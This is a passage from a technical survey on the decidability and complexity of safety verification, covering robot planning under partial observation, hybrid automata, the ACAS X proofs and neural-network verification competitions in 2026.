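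Over a finite horizon, the question is whether some policy achieves at least a given total reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this is P-complete if the robot sees the full state and PSPACE-complete if it does not. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) states the condition that the horizon must be shorter than the number of states.

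Without a limit on the horizon, the question becomes undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every partially observed process, whether some policy succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Their proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. A robot without working sensors faces the same problem, because it must choose a sequence of commands without learning what they achieve. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, add that even approximating the highest achievable probability is undecidable.

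Oddly, the stricter requirement that the robot stay safe with probability one is decidable. The exact probabilities no longer matter, only which states are possible. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) uses the same fact for the task of reaching a goal with certainty while avoiding bad states. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ sets of possible states, so the verifier can proceed as follows:

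1. List all sets of states that the robot might consider possible at some moment.
2. Delete every set that contains a collision.
3. Delete every set in which each available action might lead to a deleted set.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing more disappears.

A safe policy exists exactly if the set of possible starting states remains after the algorithm removes every set from which safety cannot be guaranteed. For one person on a floor of 400 cells, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ sets of possible positions, or about 10¹²⁰. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. By the time hierarchy theorem, EXPTIME strictly contains P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem. A safe policy may also need exponential memory.

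Some requirements are undecidable even when they need only hold with probability one. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, an algorithm can decide whether some policy makes the robot return to the loading bay infinitely often with probability one, but no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy ensures with probability one that the robot eventually leaves a restricted zone for good.

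Designers can avoid this undecidability by limiting the policy's memory. A robot with 32 possible readings, four memory states and five actions has (5 × 4)¹²⁸ possible deterministic policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁶⁶. Each policy turns the process into a Markov chain that a computer can check, so the question is decidable, but there are too many policies to try them all in practice. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a related problem remains decidable for groups of agents with bounded memory, even if they see only part of the state and the transition probabilities are uncertain. The computation required rises sharply if the number of uncertain quantities has no fixed limit.

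### Two robots that cannot share what they see

Bernstein and colleagues consider two robots that push a box together but cannot practically communicate at every step, so each must act on its own observations alone. They prove that deciding whether two or more such agents have policies that achieve a given total reward over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

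The proof uses the NEXP-complete problem of deciding whether a given set of square tiles can cover an n × n grid under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each robot. Each robot names a tile for its cell, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. For instance, the answers must match if both robots see the same cell. Neither robot knows which cell the other saw, so they can avoid every loss only if they have agreed on a tiling of the whole grid.

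The environment can pick the cells in 4 log₂ n steps. For a grid of about a million by a million cells, that is 80 steps, but the robots' policies must cover about a trillion cells.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an exact way to turn the team's problem into one for a single planner, but the new problem has infinitely many states, so the translation does not make the original easy to solve.

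These results are about finding policies. If both robots already have finite-state policies, together they form a Markov chain, and a verifier can compute the probability of failure in time polynomial in the number of joint states. Designers can therefore find a policy by any method, including machine learning, and use a verifier to check only the result, provided it is small enough.

### Teams of any size

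A manufacturer may want to know that its robots are safe in teams of any size. Checking teams of two, three and four does not establish whether a team of fifty is safe. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* credits Apt and Kozen (1986) with proving that the problem is undecidable in general, even though each team has only finitely many states.

In Esparza's argument (*Keeping a Crowd Safe*, 2014), robots stand in a row and each simulates one cell of a Turing machine's tape. Each robot stores the symbol in its cell, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's state. It exchanges messages with its left and right neighbours. If the machine halts, it has used a finite number of cells, so a large enough team can simulate the whole run. If the halting step triggers a collision, some team is unsafe exactly when the machine halts.

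This argument needs robots that know their place in the row. If all of them run the same finite-state program and cannot tell one another apart, the problem becomes decidable. Esparza asks whether any robot in a team of any size can reach an unsafe state, and the cost depends on how the robots communicate:

| Communication between identical robots | Cost of checking every team size |
|---|---|
| Broadcasts that all the others must receive | Grows faster than any primitive recursive function |
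| Shared memory that a robot can lock | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Meetings in pairs, with one special leader | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Shared memory without locks, with leaders | NP-complete |
| Meetings in pairs, without a leader | Polynomial |

The growth in the first row exceeds that of every function a program can compute if it must fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. The problem is still decidable because the verifier only has to count how many robots are in each state. It starts from the unsafe situations and works backwards. If a situation can lead to an unsafe one, adding more robots does not remove that danger, so a finite list of the smallest dangerous situations is enough to describe all of them. The search always ends, but in the worst case it takes far too long to be practical.

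In the polynomial case, the verifier starts with the robots' initial state, adds every state that a robot can reach by itself or by meeting another robot, and repeats this until it finds no new states. For a program with 25 states, at most 24 rounds can add new states, regardless of the size of the team.

Such a team can never guarantee that only one robot occupies a given cell. If ten robots can bring one of them into the cell, then twenty robots can split into two groups of ten that each do the same in turn, leaving two robots in the cell. Preventing this requires an addition such as a central scheduler that acts as a leader, which makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete.

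Sometimes a proof for small teams covers all larger ones. The size of the largest team that the verifier needs to check is called the cutoff. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, reports cutoffs between two and five for processes arranged in a ring that pass around a token carrying no information. For another class of systems, in which a process may wait until at least one other process is in a given state, the cutoff is the number of local states plus two.

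For a robot with 25 local states, this means checking teams of up to 27 robots. A team of 27 has 25²⁷, or about 6 × 10³⁷, joint states. Since the robots are identical, the verifier can count how many are in each state instead of tracking them individually, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second would need a little under three days.

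## Physical motion and continuous time

Model checking lists or counts states, which works when a robot moves in whole steps from cell to cell. But a physical robot's position and speed vary continuously, so even one robot on an empty floor has infinitely many states. A proof can cover all of them if someone finds an invariant.

### A braking robot

Suppose the robot drives at speed v straight towards a person who stands still at distance d, and brakes with constant deceleration a. While it brakes, v falls at rate a and d falls at rate v. The robot stops in time if v² ≤ 2ad when braking begins. The proof compares how the two sides change:

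- v² changes at the rate 2v × (−a) = −2av.
- 2ad changes at the rate 2a × (−v) = −2av.

v² and 2ad change at the same rate, so v² − 2ad stays constant. If v² ≤ 2ad holds at the start, it holds until the robot stops. Since v² is never negative, d cannot become negative either, so the robot never passes the point where the person stands.

With v = 2 m/s and a = 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop. If it starts braking at a distance d = 3 m from the person, v² − 2ad is 4 − 6 = −2. This value stays constant during braking, so when the robot has stopped and v is zero, −2d = −2 and the robot is 1 m from the person. This argument does not require calculating the robot's position at any moment in between, and it works for every speed, distance and deceleration.

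If the controller reads its sensors only every half second, the robot can cover another metre at 2 m/s before it reacts, so it needs 3 m. In general, with a delay τ, it needs d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a). If it may also accelerate at 1 m/s² during that half second, it travels 1.125 m, reaches 2.5 m/s and then needs 3.125 m to stop, for a total of 4.25 m.

A controller that accelerates only when it has this much room, and otherwise brakes, keeps v² ≤ 2ad true in every cycle. The robot is then safe however long it runs, provided that the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least a.

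### Timed and hybrid automata

Computer scientists describe systems like this one as hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has four parts:

- a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking"
- a finite number of real-valued variables, such as d and v
- rules for each mode, usually differential equations, that determine how the variables change over time
- jumps between modes, each with a condition on the variables (a guard) and possibly new values for some of them

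In a timed automaton, every variable is a clock. All clocks run at the same speed, guards compare them with whole numbers, and a jump can only reset a clock to zero. This is enough to describe deadlines and timeouts. According to *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013), Alur and Dill showed that reachability for timed automata is decidable and PSPACE-complete.

Their method groups the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many regions. For two clocks, the readings x = 2.3, y = 1.6 and the readings x = 2.4, y = 1.9 fall in the same region, because the whole parts match and in both cases y reaches its next whole number before x does. The automaton can make the same jumps in the same order from either pair, so a verifier needs to examine only one. Once a clock exceeds the largest number in any guard, its exact reading no longer matters. The number of regions can still be huge. For ten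 clocks and guards with numbers up to 600, the usual upper bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁰.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) reports that checking timed automata is easy with one clock but already PSPACE-complete with three. It also reports that some questions about timed automata are undecidable, such as whether an automaton accepts every possible sequence of timed events.

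Physical quantities rarely change at the speed of a clock. In a rectangular automaton, each variable changes at a rate between fixed bounds, as when a battery loses 1% to 2% of its charge per minute. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives two restrictions, due to Henzinger and colleagues, that make reachability decidable for such automata:

- Whenever a jump changes the rate of a variable, it also gives the variable a new value.
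- No guard compares two variables that change at different rates.

Automata that meet these conditions are called "initialised", and reachability for them is also PSPACE-complete. The proof translates them into timed automata. For example, a variable that starts at zero and rises at 3 units per minute reaches 60 exactly when a clock reaches 20 minutes.

Few robots fit this class. The braking robot does not, because d changes at a rate that depends on v. A robot's battery does not either, because its charge stays the same at the moment the robot docks and the battery switches from draining to charging.

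Batteries are in fact enough to make reachability undecidable. A counter machine is a program with two counters, which it can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that such machines can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide whether they halt. To imitate one, give the robot two batteries of unlimited capacity and one mode for each line of the program:

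- To raise a counter, the robot charges the matching battery by one unit, which takes a minute, and leaves the other idle.
- To lower a counter, it discharges the matching battery for a minute.
- To test for zero, it checks whether the battery is empty.

If the "halt" mode drives the robot into a person, the robot collides if and only if the machine halts. Batteries with limited capacity would suffice if the automaton could store the number n as a charge of 1/2ⁿ and measure it with unlimited precision. Henzinger and colleagues showed that even clocks the automaton can pause make the problem undecidable.

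### Limited time and limited precision

For a digital program, a limit on the number of steps makes safety decidable. A limit on time is weaker, because a hybrid automaton can make any number of jumps within a second. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a given time is decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease, even if the automata are not initialised. If variables can both rise and fall, as the charge of a battery does, the problem is undecidable. The decidable case is NEXP-complete, according to *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012).

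Undecidability proofs of this kind depend on exact values, which no sensor can measure. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, therefore allow a small error δ. Let φ be the statement "at every moment in the next ten seconds, the robot's distance from the person is greater than zero", and let δ be 1 cm. Their algorithm always finishes and returns one of two answers:

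- φ is true.
- φ becomes false if "greater than zero" is replaced by "greater than 1 cm".

If the robot stops a metre from the person, only "φ is true" is correct. If it hits the person, only the other answer is correct. If it stops 5 mm away, both are correct and the algorithm may return either. An engineer who approves a robot only when the answer is "φ is true" will never approve one that hits the person, but may reject one that stops less than 1 cm away.

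The method works for any computable functions, including sines and exponentials. Every variable in φ must range over a bounded interval, so the method cannot cover unlimited time. It also does not give exact answers near the boundary. To apply it to a hybrid automaton, a tool writes a limited number of jumps as one formula, as in bounded model checking. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes a solver, dReal, that handles formulas of the form "there are values such that …" and produces proofs that another program can check.

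### Enclosing every run

Many tools compute an over-approximation of the reachable states instead:

1. Enclose all possible starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Compute a shape that contains every state the system can reach during the next short time step, with a margin for calculation errors.
3. Repeat this from the new shape until the end of the horizon. If a shape touches a guard, follow the jump as well.
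4. If none of the shapes touches a bad state, the system is safe up to the horizon.

This method is sound but incomplete. Suppose the robot begins to brake at a distance between 3 and 3.2 m and a speed between 1.9 and 2 m/s. After a tenth of a second, the smallest box around all possible states covers distances from 2.805 to 3.015 m and speeds from 1.8 to 1.9 m/s. The box includes a state the robot cannot reach, with a distance of 2.805 m and a speed of 1.8 m/s. The robot can be that close only if it started at 2 m/s, and then it is still moving at 1.9 m/s.

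These impossible states accumulate from step to step, and the box may eventually touch the person even though no real run does. Taking shorter steps, using shapes that fit more closely or splitting the starting set into smaller parts reduces the error but takes more computing time. Most such calculations also stop at a fixed time horizon.

### Proof from an invariant

A proof like the one for the braking robot covers runs of any duration. Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, makes such proofs mechanical. It states safety properties in the form p → [α]q, which means that every run of α from a state where p holds ends in a state where q holds. The program α is a hybrid program, which combines ordinary commands with differential equations. For the braking robot, p is v² ≤ 2ad, α is braking for any length of time until the robot stops, and q is d ≥ 0.

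The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks these proofs. A person or a search procedure supplies the invariant, and the prover calculates the derivatives and reduces the rest to questions about real numbers. The search for an invariant is not guaranteed to succeed. If it fails, the system may be unsafe, or the right invariant may be hard to find.

Alfred Tarski proved that the remaining questions are decidable if they contain only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" over the real numbers. His method removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, after t seconds of braking, the robot's distance from the person is d − vt + at²/2. This is negative at some time t exactly when v² > 2ad, which does not contain t. The decision procedure can therefore produce the braking condition by itself.

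This result holds for real numbers, but the same kind of statement about whole numbers is undecidable. Adding the sine function to real arithmetic also makes it undecidable, because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number. Gao and colleagues can allow sines only because they accept an error δ.

Removing quantifiers is also slow, and in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If a procedure needed 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for n variables, a computer that runs a billion steps per second would take about four seconds for five variables and 585 years for six. Practical problems often take much less time than the worst case, but proofs about real systems can easily involve more than a dozen variables.

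### Checking a collision-avoidance system for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent collisions between large aircraft. The system gives the pilot vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses the advice using a large table of scores that its designers computed from a Markov decision process.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, wanted to know when this advice is safe. The table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions, which made direct verification infeasible. They proceeded as follows:

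1. They modelled an encounter as a hybrid program. The other aircraft keeps a constant velocity, and the pilot follows the advice within a fixed delay and with at least a given vertical acceleration.
2. They derived a formula for the safe region of each piece of advice. This region contains the positions and speeds from which following the advice keeps the aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.
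3. They proved in KeYmaera X that no such near-collision occurs in the model as long as all advice satisfies the formula.
4. They compared the formula with the advice in the table.

The proof had 18 variables, and most of the work went into simplifying the arithmetic. Delays, speeds and accelerations are symbols in the proof, so the result also applies to later versions of the table.

For the comparison, a cluster of ten machines with 48 cores each checked 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice in about eight days. About 196 billion of these had no earlier advice. In about 15 billion of them, the table's advice fell outside the safe region even though other available advice would have been inside it. Many of these cases are harmless, because ACAS X is designed to start with mild advice and strengthen it later if necessary.

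Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which covers advice that later advice can still correct. Under this theorem, between 32 million and 899 million violations remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Some of these may not be dangerous, because the formulas are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

Some of the advice was clearly bad. In one case, an aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet above it and 4,000 feet ahead, descends at 1,500 feet per minute. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If both continue, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the other. But ACAS X advises "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once and receives no further advice, the two come within about 30 feet vertically. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

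In another case, both aircraft were descending, and the advice was to maintain the descent. No later advice could prevent a near-collision, although an initial instruction to climb could have.

Jeannin and colleagues proved that the safe regions are safe in their model, but they call the comparison with the table a thorough test and not a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries, and they checked only the entries. The comparison also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later removed the assumption of constant velocity by modelling the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre.

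### What current tools can handle

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems, though the organisers do not rank the tools. Four reports, each titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the 2026 results for systems without neural controllers. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) cover linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of variables and inputs. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) cover nonlinear systems, Bu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) cover systems whose rates of change have constant bounds in each mode, and Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) cover theorem provers.

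| System | Dynamics | Continuous variables | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | Linear | 125,000 | 1,193 s (CORA) |
| Randomly generated system | Linear | 5,000 | 27 s (CORA) |
| Spacecraft approach, aborted at any time up to 240 minutes | Linear | 4 | 239 s (CORA) |
| Spacecraft approach, aborted between 120 and 150 minutes | Nonlinear | 4 | 37 to 141 s (three tools) |
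| Car following a planned path | Nonlinear | 10 | 32 to 573 s (three tools) |
| Power grid after a fault | Nonlinear | 15, with 27 algebraic equations | 299 s (CORA) |
| Clocks in a computer network | Constant bounds | 13 | 0.1 s (BACH) |

Linear systems without jumps scale best, although neither participating tool, CORA or JuliaReach, solved the heat problem with a million variables. The random systems are probably a better guide to everyday use, because the developers could not tune their tools to them in advance. CORA solved the random systems at all six sizes, while JuliaReach solved none with more than 100 variables.

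Uncertainty about when a system switches modes can affect the difficulty of verification more than the number of variables does. For a spacecraft that aborts its approach at exactly 120 minutes, the verification tool CORA takes 11 seconds and another tool, JuliaReach, takes about one. If the spacecraft may abort at any time, CORA takes 239 seconds and JuliaReach produces no result.

The nonlinear systems are far smaller, yet the car took CORA 152 seconds and DynIbex 573 seconds when disturbances were allowed to vary. JuliaReach had the fastest time, 32 seconds, but on an easier problem in which the disturbances were unknown constants. CORA was the only tool to verify the power grid, over a horizon of five seconds.

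The network model has 4,194,304 modes, but BACH checked only the first 30 jumps. BACH looks for sequences of modes that could lead to a violation and tests each one separately, so it doesn't need to build the full list of modes. XSpeed took 76 seconds for a version with 16,384 modes and returned no result for the larger versions.

An invariant helps in one of the nonlinear problems, a model of a chemical reaction. The sum of three concentrations stays constant because their rates of change cancel, as in the braking proof. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds for all reaction rates and unlimited time. Tools that enclose the reachable states took between 25 and 6,432 seconds to bound the sum, and only for particular rates and up to time 40.

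The other problem is a system of two coupled oscillators, for which no such simple invariant is readily available. JuliaReach verified the system up to time 7 in 0.4 seconds. CORA took 571 seconds because its developers had to split the starting set into 13 parts to keep the enclosure from growing too large. KeYmaera X verified only a simplified version up to time 0.1, which took 54 million proof steps.

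Theorem provers still need human help with harder problems, but less than before. Among 141 nonlinear problems without jumps, KeYmaera X proved 101 with human-written proof scripts and 85 automatically, up from 59 automatic proofs in 2025. Mitsch and colleagues also tested it on eight larger case studies of trains, aircraft and robots. It proved all eight with scripts, in about nine seconds on average, and five without help. The other three involve more complex arithmetic.

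## A single pass through a neural network

The proofs about the braking robot and ACAS X started from formulas that people had written. A neural network is also a formula, but training sets its numbers, often millions of them, and nobody can find an invariant by reading them. For a network that makes a single pass from input to output, the safety question is still easy to state. Given a region of inputs and a set of bad outputs, does any input in the region produce a bad output?

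A feed-forward network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum z. The most common activation function is ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise.

### Bounds and case splits

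Suppose two robots drive along an aisle of length 1, at positions x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. A network with two neurons computes the distance between them:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The distance can never exceed 1, so let the bad outputs be those above 1.5. The simplest check computes a range for each quantity in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1. Each neuron therefore returns a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range contains bad outputs, so the check fails even though the network is safe. The calculation allows both neurons to return 1 at once, but they are never both active. The boxes around the braking robot's states had the same weakness.

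Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron for x₂ − x₁ returns 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the neuron for x₁ − x₂ returns 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1.

Verifiers automate this as branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole region, and if these do not exclude the bad outputs, they pick a neuron, split on whether it is active, and compute new bounds for each case. Once a case fixes the state of every neuron, the network is linear there, and a linear program gives the exact answer in polynomial time. The method therefore always finishes, but n neurons can lead to 2ⁿ cases. Some tools split the input region instead, which works well if the network has few inputs.

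Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, the two neurons together return at most (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without a split. Linear bounds can still be too loose. For the same range of z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − ½) is at most ½, but the best linear bounds only prove that it is at most ¾. After a split on the sign of z, they prove the bound of ½.

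### Why finding a violation is hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues claimed that deciding whether a network has a violation is NP-complete. The claim was right, but both halves of the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange found and repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, since a program can run the network on that input and check the output. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that those numbers have few enough digits to write down. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) instead use a certificate that records whether each neuron is active. Fixing this pattern turns the network into a linear function, and a linear program then determines whether a violation with that pattern exists. They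 add that the missing limit on the digits follows from this argument, and that the argument works for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces.

The hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and the network evaluates the formula as follows:

1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
2. "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
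3. The output is the sum over all conditions. It counts as bad if it equals the number of conditions.

Some choice of true and false then satisfies the formula exactly when some input of zeros and ones produces a bad output. But the inputs can also be fractions. If every input is ½, the three terms in each condition add up to 1.5, so every condition returns 1 and every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues had added neurons to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange showed that fractions were still possible. Their version requires ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½ for every input x. This sum is the network for the distance between two robots, with one robot at ½, and the distance is ½ only if x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the flaw differently in a later version of their paper.

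Since finding a violation is NP-complete, proving that there is none is coNP-complete. According to Sälzer and Lange, finding a violation remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and constants can take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. With 20 such neurons, for example, a verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs.

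### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones that advises on turns. Its designers had trained 45 small networks to approximate a large table of scores. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked is that the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a given limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

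With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons. Most of them can never occur, because there are only five inputs. A layer of 50 neurons cuts a five-dimensional region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so six layers allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns, which is still far too many to try one by one. Reluplex avoids considering the active and inactive cases separately for most neurons. It solves the linear part of the problem first, allowing values that break the ReLU rule, and then repairs those values one at a time. It splits into cases only for neurons that it has to repair repeatedly.

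*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some did not finish. In that competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each case in a series of 45 in which the property holds. Modern graphics processors account for part of the improvement.

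The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47, so some of these networks give advice that their specification forbids. A new series of 50 questions tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that a larger input leads to a larger output. The test compares two runs, as self-composition does, and four tools found violations in all 50. A proof covers only the advice at one moment, but whether the aircraft stay apart depends on what happens as the network gives advice repeatedly.

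### The 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main part of the competition had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

Most properties require robustness, meaning that small changes to an input, such as slightly different pixel values, do not change the network's classification. Others limit the error of a network that predicts where a record is stored in a database, or require that a network's plan for a power grid not overload the lines by more than a set tolerance. A few cover every state of a control system within given bounds, for example, to show that a small drone's controller is stable.

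The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN for some of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
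| Small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small images, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks within the 480-second limit. Their neurons return only −1 or 1, so the output jumps instead of changing gradually.

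The 94% success rate is not a reliable estimate for an arbitrary network, because the teams voted on which tasks to include in the main part and most tuned their tools to them. On the other hand, some proposers had removed the instances that a simple method could already verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a violation and then computes linear bounds without splits, still solved 1,551 instances. It found 1,007 violations, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544 instances safe. Most of the extra computing effort therefore goes into proving safety.

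One task consists of 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks much as in the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 formulas. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 violations but completed none of the 50 proofs.

Some questions remain unanswered even with longer time limits. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out, including 14% of those for one network. All of the networks had undergone certified training, which trains a network to produce outputs that a verifier can bound tightly. This makes proofs easier, but many correct answers remain unproved. One network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the tool could certify the answer for 66.0% of all images when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255.

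### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of that task had removed nearly all instances with known violations and warn that the task may not reveal unsound tools. Since ACT received penalties on other tasks, its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

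Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances without a penalty, including a set in which the designers had hidden violations from the usual search methods. This is good evidence of careful testing, but it does not prove that Vibecheck is sound. The organisers want to require tools to attach a proof that another program can check.

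The sentence-classification task shows how narrow a correct proof can be. It uses small networks that recognise, for example, requests for medical advice or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The verification problem is to determine whether the small network gives the same classification everywhere in the smallest box containing the numbers for a collected set of rewordings of a sentence. Such a network could serve as the judge in an output filter. But the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody collected may fall outside the box. A violation inside the box may also not correspond to any actual sentence.

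### The numbers a network computes with

The NP-completeness result assumes ReLU or another activation function made of straight pieces, and exact arithmetic. Changing either assumption changes the problem.

Some networks use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1). Nobody knows whether an algorithm can verify all such networks exactly. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that for networks with ReLU and three smooth functions, including the sigmoid, this question is equivalent to one Tarski raised in the 1950s, which asks whether statements about real numbers remain decidable if they may also contain eˣ.

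One direction of the equivalence is easy to see, because a question about a sigmoid network can be written as a statement about eˣ. The other direction needs networks that can express multiplication. They can do this with ln(ReLU(x) + 1), one of the three functions, because logarithms turn products into sums, which a network can compute. Questions about networks only concern whether certain values exist, while Tarski's problem also allows "for every". This difference doesn't affect the equivalence, because every statement about real numbers and eˣ is equivalent to one that only uses "there is".

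Allowing a small error makes the problem decidable, as it did for the braking robot's equations. Isac and colleagues note that deciding whether a network's output can come within ε of a limit is NP-complete for both smooth activation functions and ReLU.

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning that they store each number in a few bits to save memory. Such a network has only finitely many possible inputs, so verification is always decidable, but it can be harder than for networks with real numbers. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks exactly is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. This result probably matters little for a network with 8-bit numbers. A violating input for such a network is short, and a program can check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP. Unless NP equals PSPACE,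 verification can be PSPACE-hard only if the numbers are extremely long compared with the description of the network.

A proof about real numbers may also fail on the computer that runs the network, because computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. The same network can therefore produce different outputs on two machines that add numbers in different orders, and an output that is safe in the proof may be unsafe when a machine computes it.

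This caused disputes in earlier competitions because one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample that was valid only within the permitted rounding error. Since 2026 a counterexample overrules a proof only if its input meets the specification exactly and produces a bad output when run through a fixed reference program. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference program also rounds, so results very close to the limit still depend on the software. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

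### Transformers and texts of any length

The networks so far have a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle read a text of any length, so a verifier may have to determine whether any text, however long, leads to a bad output. For each position in the text, the transformer's attention mechanism scores the other positions and combines the information from them, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

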